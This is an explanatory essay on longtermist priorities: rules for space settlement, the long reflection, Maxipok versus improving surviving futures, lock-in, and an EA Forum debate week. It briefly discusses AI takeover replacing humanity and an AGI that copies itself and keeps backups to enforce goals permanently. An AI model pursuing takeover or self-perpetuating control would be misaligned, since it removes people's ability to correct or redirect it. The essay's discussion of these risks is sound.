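Existing law leaves most of this open. The Outer Space Treaty forbids nations to appropriate space, but it is unclear which private uses would break it. A 2015 American law lets citizens and companies own what they extract from asteroids and the Moon. The Artemis Accords, non-binding agreements that the United States has signed with dozens of countries, also accept resource extraction. Japan's Hayabusa2 and America's OSIRIS-REx missions brought back asteroid material, and few people objected when the space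 agencies treated it as their own.

Forethought would like countries to delay large-scale settlement and to restrict who can claim resources. One possible rule would bar any country or company from harnessing most of the sun's output, or claiming most accessible stars and galaxies, this century. A rule could also take effect only once the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's. Ord suggested that any new space law include a clause making travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement. Forethought thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today, because governments consider rapid expansion into space extremely unlikely within the next few decades. For the same reason, governments aren't discussing stronger rules, and they may take the subject seriously only a few years before settlement begins.

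### Would the first settlers own space for good?

One reason to decide these rules early is that, as Forethought suggests, the first settlers could keep their star systems forever, because defending a system is probably easier than attacking it. An attacker has to move forces across many light years, probably in view of the defender. It can see only where the defender's equipment was years ago, while the defender can keep moving that equipment at random. A cloud of dust around the system would cause explosions in anything that arrived near light speed. As a last resort, the defender could threaten to destroy its own resources, leaving the attacker nothing to win.

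If that is right, how people first share out the stars could matter for billions of years. Under "finders keepers", the groups most powerful when settlement begins would keep their lead. An auction would favour whoever is richest then. Owners could still trade or give away their systems, but the final distribution would depend heavily on the first one.

Forethought isn't confident about defence, and the argument depends on more than defenders having a general advantage. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* estimates that once both sides have surrounded their stars with solar collectors, a defender would need only about a fifth of the attacker's resources, and perhaps as little as a twentieth. New settlers don't have this protection. The first to arrive may be only a few years ahead of the next, and fights between spacecraft probably favour the attacker, so ownership could remain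 undecided for around 20 years after landing.

Even a five-to-one advantage for defenders wouldn't protect everyone. It would protect the owner of one star against another owner of one star, but an owner of six similar stars could overwhelm a neighbour with one if it could use all their power in the attack. A first wave that left holdings very unequal might therefore lead to more conquest later. Values could also change even if borders didn't, since ideas can still spread between star systems, as Forethought points out.

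The race may also be over before anyone leaves the solar system. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* guesses that about 70% of the long-term outcome will depend on competition on Earth, 30% on competition for the sun's energy, and almost none on the race between the stars. Because solar collectors can power the production of more collectors, a small head start might leave one side with about five times as much energy as its rival after 36 years. A rival that noticed a $500 million project four years late might have to spend $40 billion to catch up. One commenter replied that most of the necessary technology doesn't exist and that closing the gap would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme. Another suspected that growth on Earth would already have decided the matter. If competition on Earth or for the sun's energy decides the outcome, a ban on interstellar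 launches alone would come too late.

### Could anyone enforce a wait?

Delay loses little only if everybody waits. If one group leaves a century early at nearly the speed of light, it stays a century ahead, and those who kept the agreement find nearly every galaxy taken. Each percentage point of risk that the early group takes everything and wastes it lowers the future's expected value by 1%, as much as a century of waiting at 0.01% extra risk a year. For waiting to be worthwhile when that risk is 10%, F would have to reach about 11.2% in the cases where the agreement holds.

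Forethought compares such agreements to a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each side would gain by cheating in a single round, but when the game repeats and each side can see what the other did, they can punish cheating in later rounds, which makes cooperation much easier. Forethought applies this mainly to the United States and China slowing AI development and industrial growth, where each would probably discover the other's cheating and the leaders of both have reason to fear a sudden upheaval.

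Launches fit the comparison less well. Nobody can call back a probe that has already left, so inspectors would have to catch a cheat beforehand. In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, building the collectors takes about 36 years, including 31 years of mining, but launching the probes takes only about six hours of the collectors' output, so inspectors would mainly need to watch construction. This could be hard at first, because thin collectors are almost invisible edge-on, and a builder could work on the far side of the sun or pretend to run an asteroid mine. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* puts the chance of hiding a project this way at only about 20%, and even then not for long.

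Hanson thinks enforcement is a much bigger problem. In the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that many small choices add up, within decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take far stronger control than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and he thinks that control could fairly be called "world government". This is a strong objection to a reflection that freezes society, but a weaker one to a rule that forbids only claims beyond the solar system, since people could go on changing everything else.

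### Could the wait itself become the mistake?

A government strong enough to enforce a wait might never end it. Hanson imagines people growing used to a static world of debate and coming to see it as ideal. If ending the regime required a broad consensus, a small group could block it forever. In the discussion under *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one participant said even an endless reflection would be better than extinction by AI or an economy that strips away human values. Hanson replied that he would prefer an unconstrained world of emulated human minds to an endless reflection.

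Bad rulers could use the same means to keep power. Forethought describes leaders who secure power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and use those 20 to secure the next 40. If their chance of losing power is 20% in the first period and halves with each later period, they have about a 65% chance of never losing it. If the chance stayed at 20% in every period, they would certainly lose power eventually.

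Expiry dates help with Hanson's worry. If the wait ends unless a large majority votes to renew it, a small group can end it but can't prolong it. Expiry dates help less against rulers who control the vote.

Stagnation could also make people worse at thinking. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* argues that people with false beliefs tend to fail in war, trade and engineering, and that without these tests the ideas that spread would be those that flatter or intimidate people. In an economy that doesn't grow, one person's gain is another's loss, so people would use moral arguments to fight over shares. Japan shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, and the post's author knows of no great intellectual advance from that period. Free movement between countries might show which societies people prefer, but MacAskill has also suggested limiting each country's population,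 and a country at its limit would have to turn people away.

This objection too depends on what people are forbidden to do during the wait. The sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an economy whose energy use grew by 3% a year could keep growing for at least 700 years without leaving the solar system. If people were also kept from using most of the sun's output, growth would reach its limit much sooner. Forethought still wants some rule of this kind, to stop one country from outgrowing the rest.

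### Who pays for the wait?

People alive now would bear the risks of waiting but see few of the benefits. Forethought grants that special obligations to the present generation count in moral decisions and generally favour work on survival. An extra 0.01% risk of extinction each year means about 800,000 expected deaths a year among people living today. Apart from the extinction risk, a ban on interstellar claims would do them little harm, because few of them could expect to use another star's resources. Slowing AI development could harm them far more if it also delayed medicine that would have saved some of the 62 million people who die each year.

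### Would thinking improve anyone's values?

All of this assumes that F rises during the wait. Dai doubts that lack of time is the problem. He lists flaws that he thinks would survive a long period of thought: people are bad at philosophy and don't realise it, they use morality to compete for status, and plausible arguments easily mislead them. He prefers a "long self-correction" that would fix such flaws before humanity builds extremely powerful technology. He is hopeful because people have made moral progress over very long periods. Nobody fully understands why, so he wants to preserve the conditions in which it happened.

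Ord replied that he sees the two proposals as parts of the same thing. He thinks the long reflection would continue the untidy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society that has already improved morality. He would be cautious about formalising it, because that could trap people in a mistake. He would also have people use the time to learn what is physically possible.

Another participant in the discussion of *The Long (Self-)Correction* objected that a reflection process has no single result, because people's conclusions depend on the order in which they encounter ideas. The participant added that people's intuitions about strange futures are as unreliable as a teenager's certainty about wanting to be a doctor. Someone else replied that the values a person reaches through a process they endorse are their true values. That may be a fair answer for one person, but a whole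 society's process might reach values that many of its members reject.

Under the break-even rule, even a small expected increase in F can offset the risk of waiting. A century of reflection with a 2% chance of doubling F from 10% to 20%, a 2% chance of halving it, and no effect otherwise would raise F to 10.1% on average, enough to offset an extra risk of 0.01% a year. The calculation favors reflection because a low F has more room to rise than to fall. It favors reflection less if a failed reflection could produce a future worse than extinction.

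Thinking may also take much less than a century. *The Most Important Thing We'll Ever Do* suggests that superintelligent AI philosophers should do much of this thinking before anyone takes over space. F would have to rise only from 10% to 10.001% to justify a one-year wait that added 0.01% risk. Dai's worry still applies, since people with poor judgement would have to decide which AI systems to trust.

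### Leaving first and deciding on the way

A civilization might avoid the wait by claiming galaxies first and deciding later how to use them. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* recommends reflecting and expanding at the same time, and Andrew Kao suggested on the EA Forum that settlers could reflect during journeys of thousands or millions of years. Forethought describes probes that carry AI and robots and, when they arrive, build radio telescopes to listen for further instructions.

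There would be plenty of time to send the probes instructions after launch. Probes that keep up 99% of light speed can travel 99% as far as a radio message, which can reach 16.5 billion light years, so a message sent up to about 165 million years after the probes could still reach them. But the probes would obey whoever had launched them. People would still have to agree before the launch on who could send the instructions, and a launcher who broke the agreement afterwards would already control the galaxies.

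## Should effort go to survival or to better use?

Misuse may lose more value than extinction does, but people should work on the problem where their effort achieves most, which may be the smaller one. In 2003 Bostrom told total utilitarians to make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four". He later defended Maxipok, a rule of thumb for doing good impartially that puts avoiding existential catastrophe first. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that the rule overlooks some of the best ways to help.

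### What Maxipok assumes

MacAskill and Assadi split the benefit of any action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript x marks the action, and b marks a baseline in which people waste the same time or money. The benefit is:

$$\Delta EV_x = (P_x - P_b)\,K_b + P_x\,(K_x - K_b)$$

They call (Pₓ − P_b)K_b the action's existential impact and Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b) its trajectory impact.

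Suppose P starts at 80% and K at 0.1. A biosecurity programme raises P to 82% and leaves K unchanged, so its benefit is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. A treaty that spreads control over advanced AI raises P only to 81% but also raises K to 0.102. Its existential impact is 0.001 and its trajectory impact is about 0.0016, for a total of about 0.0026. The treaty does more good, but under Maxipok the biosecurity programme ranks higher because it raises P more.

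Maxipok is reliable only if such treaties are rare or impossible. They would be if the value of the future will almost certainly be close to either zero or some very high figure, and nothing people do can move it anywhere else. Forethought calls this assumption Dichotomy. Under it, K is nearly the same whatever anyone does, so only P is worth working on.

### Is the future all or nothing?

Bostrom suggested that many sufficiently good civilizations would move towards the best possible track over time. Forethought compares this to a planet's gravity capturing anything that comes close enough. If so, a civilization good enough to achieve 1% of what was possible might end up achieving 90%. Dichotomy would also hold if every surviving civilization drifted into the same mediocre state, since nobody could change K then either.

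MacAskill and Assadi reply with the case of an immortal dictator who controls everything. The future would depend on what he wanted, and he might learn what is valuable without caring about it. The case shows that survival can lead to many different outcomes, but not how likely each one is. Their argument relies more on Forethought's wider doubts about moral convergence, described earlier.

A ceiling on value could also support Dichotomy, but only if it happened to be at the right height. If it were too high, many surviving futures would fall far short of it. If the world had nearly reached it already, people would have little reason to care about the long-run future.

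A limit on how good the future can be also doesn't imply a limit on how bad it can be. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system that will be full of beings in excruciating pain. Someone can leave it alone or build a new technology. The technology has a probability p of painlessly ending everything before the suffering starts, and otherwise it makes the population ten times larger. If ten times as many victims is ten times as bad, building it is right only when p is above 0.9. (The paper's condition is "less than 0.1", which seems to swap p and 1 − p.) If badness keeps growing in proportion to the number of victims, some bad futures can be enormously worse than others, and making a terrible future less terrible could be the best thing anyone does.

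One commenter on the paper doubted that vast populations would live such lives, because people who preferred death could kill themselves. He made an exception for suffering that somebody creates as a threat. His view seems too optimistic, since farmed animals can't choose death today and the owners of digital minds might not allow it.

### How much better is the best use?

Dichotomy could also hold if the best use of resources were vastly better than nearly everything else people might do with them. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever produces the most value per unit of resources "valorium". A civilization that filled the galaxies with it would have an enormously good future, and any other would achieve almost no value by comparison. They require the best likely uses to be at least a thousand times as valuable as the average of the other uses with positive value.

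If pleasure is what matters, human experience offers some hints about how much better some experiences are than others. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the bliss that came with his epilepsy. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next one. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may work the same way. Both could be true if each kind of pleasure levels off but some kinds are far better than others. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but still many times better than eating ice cream.

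MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best possible experience followed by almost ten neutral years. Anyone who prefers the ten good years must think that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as their own best moments. But this preference is weaker evidence against valorium than it looks, because most people's lives are far below their best moments. If those moments are 100 times as good as ordinary life, valorium could still be 100,000 times as good as ordinary life.

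Forethought takes no position on the size of the gap. Other theories of wellbeing provide even less basis for estimating it. Nobody knows how to tell whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

### A universe divided between good and bad users

MacAskill and Assadi's strongest argument applies even if valorium exists. Several groups might divide up space, roughly in proportion to their power when settlement begins. If groups that want to produce valorium hold 30% of the galaxies and everybody else wastes theirs, the future is worth about 0.3. The valorium producers' share could just as easily be 5% or 60%, making the future worth about 0.05 or 0.6. Slightly increasing that share would improve the future without preventing any catastrophe.

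The commenter who doubted the world of suffering replied that dividing resources among very many territories would support Dichotomy. Suppose each territory independently has a 10% chance of having a good owner. With ten equal territories, the share with good owners would typically be within about 9 percentage points of 10%, and with a million it would be within about 0.03 points. Nearly all surviving futures would then have the same value, and avoiding extinction before the division would matter most.

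The commenter is right about the clustering, but the average could still change. If better institutions before settlement raised each territory's chance of a good owner from 10% to 11%, every surviving future would become about a tenth more valuable. Dichotomy requires that nobody can do this, whereas the commenter only expects it to be hard. Territories also wouldn't be independent if a few states or companies launched most of the probes.

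The other general argument is that someone unsure whether Dichotomy holds should average over the possibilities, and an average that includes futures spread across the whole range will itself be spread out. As an exception, MacAskill and Assadi accept that the cases where Dichotomy is true could dominate the average if the best futures are far better in those cases. Some ways of comparing value across moral views imply this for valorium.

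They reply that under these methods the most extreme view always dominates unless confidence falls as fast as the stakes rise. Someone who thinks the best use might be 1,000 times as good as the others should also give some credence to 100,000 times and to ten billion times. This objection is reasonable, but it is in tension with Moorhouse and MacAskill's essay, because one of the methods it targets, giving every view the same variance, is the one they found more plausible.

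### Replies in defence of Maxipok

A critic on the EA Forum objected that MacAskill and Assadi restate Maxipok before attacking it. Bostrom called Maxipok at best a rule of thumb, and a rule of thumb can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. MacAskill and Assadi turn it into the precise claim that, in the most important decisions, any action close to the best overall must also be nearly as close to the best at reducing existential risk. The critic had broadly accepted Maxipok in the past, but doubted that he would ever have agreed to this version. To give up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding better actions, and a reason to think that people who followed the guidance would do more good.

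The paper suggests postponing irreversible decisions, preventing any one country or company from dominating advanced AI, and putting humble people in charge of designing lasting institutions. Forethought would replace Maxipok with work on "grand challenges", meaning events that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. That threshold is low, so if a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one, raising that to 10.01% is enough. Because so much would qualify, this rule gives people less help than Maxipok does in choosing what to work on.

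The same critic defended a weaker form of Dichotomy. He thinks most things that could lock in and predictably move humanity away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it would otherwise have had. Such a lock-in is itself an existential catastrophe, so anyone following Maxipok would already be trying to prevent it. He accepts some exceptions, such as an even split of the universe between a civilization that uses it well and one that doesn't.

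Whether this makes Maxipok a good guide depends on how value is distributed across the surviving futures. Suppose the chance of survival is 80%, and four out of five surviving futures lock in something worth 0.01, while the rest are worth 0.5. The average surviving future is worth about 0.11, close to MacAskill's own estimate. If the bad lock-ins count as catastrophes, preventing every catastrophe raises the value of the future from 0.09 to 0.5, while perfecting the futures worth 0.5 raises it only to 0.17. Maxipok would then be a good guide. But if every surviving future were worth 0.1, perfecting them would add 36 times as much as preventing every catastrophe, as calculated earlier. Nobody knows which distribution is closer to the truth.

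Another commenter pointed out that Maxipok is easier to agree on. The United States, China and Russia might all promise not to end the world, but they are much less likely to agree on which values or institutions should last. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok* objected that the rule assumes people know how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might make the world safer, or it might let someone reckless develop advanced AI first. This is a real problem, but it applies at least as much to improving the values of a distant civilization.

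### Can choices made this century last?

Improving the future also requires the improvement to last. A sceptic might think that the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, including those of dictatorships, world wars and changes in values. Forethought notes that this sceptic shouldn't follow Maxipok either. They should maximise the chance that some civilization from Earth survives, and would have little reason to work on preventing an AI takeover, because AI systems that replaced humanity could carry on their own civilization.

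In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), also part of the *Better Futures* series, MacAskill argues the opposite, that choices made this century could shape the future for as long as civilization lasts. One mechanism is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work people can do. Human institutions change partly because the people running them die and their successors want something else. By contrast, an AGI told to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, store backups in many places and check its current goals against the original version. The other mechanism is the division of space, which could last if defending a star system is easier than attacking one.

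*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) is a written discussion from the EA Forum's March 2025 debate week on whether to work on survival or on better futures. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen asked whether the case for better futures depends on lock-in happening soon, since extinction is permanent and changes in values usually aren't. MacAskill agreed that it largely does, and said that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He added that earlier events matter mostly by affecting a later lock-in. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

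Lock-in may also be less permanent than it sounds. A commenter on *Beyond Existential Risk* argued that an AGI would keep learning, and that new evidence could change what its goals mean to it. Rational agents also sometimes act at random, which would give people occasional chances to escape. For a regime to have an even chance of lasting a billion years, its chance of failing in any century must be below about seven in 100 million. Nothing humans have built comes close to that. Digital copying might make a regime that stable, but nobody has tested it, and an enforcer that never changed its mind could also handle surprises badly.

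The timing of lock-in matters as much as its probability. Suppose a campaign improves people's values enough that, if lock-in happened today, a surviving future would be one percentage point more valuable. The campaign's effect fades by 5% a year, there is a 50% chance of lock-in 30 years from now, and without lock-in the campaign has no lasting effect. It then raises the expected value of a surviving future by about 0.11 percentage points. With an 80% chance of survival, that does about as much good as raising the chance of survival by 0.9 percentage points. If the effect fades by 20% a year, the campaign does about 170 times less good.

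A participant in *Discussion Thread*, the page where voters in the debate week explained their votes, thought that future-focused work becomes almost meaningless within 20 years and asked for examples that have lasted longer. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is one candidate, since its ban on national claims still stands, though the ban has not yet faced a serious attempt to claim something valuable.

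### Survive first, improve later?

Another participant in *Discussion Thread* argued that dangerous technologies are most likely to cause extinction soon after people invent them, so people should concentrate on survival now and improve the future later, when they will have more time. This argument is strong if survivors can correct their mistakes, because extinction is permanent. People have often repealed bad laws and abandoned cruel customs.

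The participant gave the best counterargument in the same comment. Superintelligent AI is the main technology that might cause extinction, and people might also settle which values will last while they are building it. If both dangers arrive together, there will be no later period for fixing values. The advice to survive first works best against dangers like engineered pandemics, which could kill everyone but would not determine who controls the galaxies. Surviving first also helps only if the survivors want to correct their mistakes. Another voter similarly argued that keeping options open is not enough if nobody is thinking about better futures to choose from.

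### How far an extra dollar goes

The usual way to compare causes multiplies three quantities:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra dollar}} = \underbrace{\frac{\text{good done}}{\%\text{ of problem solved}}}_{\text{scale}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ of problem solved}}{\%\text{ more resources}}}_{\text{tractability}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\%\text{ more resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}}_{\text{neglectedness}}$$

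A million dollars increases funding by 10% in a $10 million field and by 0.1% in a $1 billion field, so it produces 100 times as much progress in the smaller field if both are equally tractable.

The *Better Futures* series estimates that the failure to flourish is about 100 times larger in scale than the risk to survival, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. Neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel, so by these estimates better futures are about 100 times more valuable to work on. The table shows how much the result depends on the inputs. Each figure is the good done by an extra dollar spent on better use, divided by the good done by an extra dollar spent on survival.

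| Ratio of scale | 10 times more neglected, 100 times less tractable | The two cancel | 100 times more neglected, 10 times less tractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (the series' estimate) | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 36 (80% chance of survival, surviving future worth 0.1) | 3.6 | 36 | 360 |
| 7.5 (averaging Forethought's most and least favourable cases) | 0.75 | 7.5 | 75 |
| 0.44 (80% chance of survival, surviving future worth 0.9) | 0.04 | 0.44 | 4.4 |

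Effort toward better use does more good than effort toward survival in most of the table. Survival comes out ahead when tractability is at the low end and the scale is more modest, or for someone who believes that most surviving futures are already nearly as good as possible. The inputs for neglectedness and tractability are guesses, and they matter as much as the scale, which has received far more analysis.

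### Who else is working on it?

In Tremlett's symposium, MacAskill argued that society will eventually spend heavily on survival. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what Americans will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. On that basis, he said, Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed all of them. For about 340 million people, the total is $3.4 trillion, so his figure is conservative. But he sees hardly any desire, even latent, to put resources outside the solar system to their best use.

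Christopher Clay, another participant, thought the official figure reflects the government's wish to avoid blame more than public feeling, since the government spends far more per life on air safety than on preventing disease. Tremlett added that departments use the figure to choose between ordinary projects, so it can't be applied to extinction. The arithmetic partly supports these objections. The $3.4 trillion comes to $10,000 per person, which many families couldn't afford, and the same method would have each American pay $1 million to avoid a 10% risk. The estimate also leaves out the temptation to let others pay, which arises because one person's contribution barely changes a risk that everybody shares.

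MacAskill didn't expect anyone to spend these sums, but he did expect spending to start as the dangers became obvious. He acknowledged that others expect the world to be caught almost completely off guard. If they are right, early work on survival is more neglected than the trillion-dollar figure suggests. Survival would still differ from the good use of distant galaxies, which almost nobody has a selfish reason to care about.

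Work on better futures may still be less neglected than it seems. One voter pointed out that the left, libertarians, environmentalists and nearly every other political movement already want to steer humanity in a better direction. Derek Shiller replied that few of them are thinking about how to manage a world where AGI is common. Both are right, since how neglected the area is depends on what counts as working on it. In the symposium, Tyler John, an adviser to philanthropists, was more cynical and described attempts to change the long-run trajectory as power grabs by people with particular values. He thought that because powerful people will fight over resources today, the neglected opportunities are those that reallocate power only in the future.

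This makes some of the work zero-sum. As one participant in *Discussion Thread* put it, if utilitarians capture 5% more of the universe, everybody else gets 5% less. Spending to promote one group's values can provoke others to spend against them, and if the two campaigns cancel out, neither achieves anything, even if the field was neglected at first. Protecting deliberation or making trade easier avoids this problem better.

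### Can anyone make the future better on purpose?

MacAskill gave reasons for optimism about the tractability of better-futures work. He said that causes differ less in tractability than in scale or neglectedness, and that nobody can be confident something won't work when hardly anyone has tried it. If better-futures work had a 10% chance of being as tractable as survival work and were otherwise useless, it would be a tenth as tractable in expectation, which is the optimistic end of the range in his series.

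He also thinks the field has many separate parts, which are unlikely to all fail. If ten parts each had an independent 10% chance of being tractable, there would be a 65% chance that at least one was. But the parts may not be independent. Rules on space, laws for digital minds and efforts to spread power all need lock-in to happen soon enough to preserve their effects, so they could all fail if it doesn't.

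The reason that moves MacAskill most is the history of work on AI takeover and engineered pandemics. A decade earlier, this work seemed hopelessly speculative, and he was very sceptical of it. Research and new organisations then turned it into a field with dozens of places to work or donate. This is encouraging, but people forget the speculative causes that didn't grow, and having organisations to fund doesn't show that the risks have fallen.

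Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, is uncomfortable with shaping the future beyond making sure that it exists. He thinks many visions of the future that seemed unobjectionable a century ago would probably seem bad to him today. Most moral views also recommend avoiding extinction. Kenneth Diao replied that if people's visions are that unreliable, the future itself may well be bad, which weakens the case for ensuring it exists. Preserving the ability to change course partly addresses Tremlett's worry because it doesn't require choosing a vision, but people would still have to decide who gets to change course, and how.

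### The debate week

During the EA Forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, users voted on whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of our extinction than to increase the value of futures where we survive. Each voter placed an avatar on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement (Tremlett 2025, *Announcing*). The Forum's page for the week gives no overall result, and a total would be hard to interpret.

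A footnote defined "our" as Earth-originating intelligent life. Under that definition, it would not count as extinction if an AI system killed every human and then built a civilization, so most work on AI safety would count as improving futures where "we" survive. MacAskill expected that few people who understood this would vote for the statement. At least one voter said he ignored the footnote. Tremlett considered counting a takeover by AI without consciousness or moral value as extinction, but Owen Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about what mattered would then also disagree about what counted as extinction.

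The size of the risk depends on how it is defined. Moorhouse put the risk of total extinction this century well below 1%, and MacAskill guessed 1–5% for passing a point of no return. Greg Colbourn, who supports a pause in AI development, put the risk at about 90% without an enforced ban on building superintelligence, which he expects would destroy the biosphere and have no moral value itself. Eliminating the risk would make the future less than about 1% more valuable in expectation on Moorhouse's figure, and about ten times as valuable on Colbourn's.

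The strongest argument for the statement combined tractability with lasting effects. Buck, one of the voters, thought improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Another voter said extinction may be the only thing people can influence whose effects will last. Both arguments can hold even if the future is far from ideal, as long as it is worth having.

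On the other side, Michael St Jules started from the view that creating happy people is no gain. On that view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would otherwise die. But if civilization survives, an astronomical number of future beings will exist, and their lives can go well or badly. MacAskill objected that almost any action changes who will exist, so nobody can benefit those particular beings. St Jules replied that on some person-affecting views, it is still better for a happier person to exist in place of a less happy one, even though creating either is no better than creating nobody. Such views give people who reject the total view a reason to care about misuse, unlike the simpler person-affecting view considered earlier.

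Some participants rejected the choice between survival and better use. Cotton-Barratt said that much of the work affects both survival and the quality of the future. Preventing one group from seizing control of advanced AI, for instance, could reduce the risk of a catastrophic war and also affect who eventually owns the galaxies. Another post argued that this mixed work has more leverage than projects aimed only at quality. One critic thought the debate was a mistake, because few projects fall clearly on one side and publicly weighing extinction against other goals could alienate allies.
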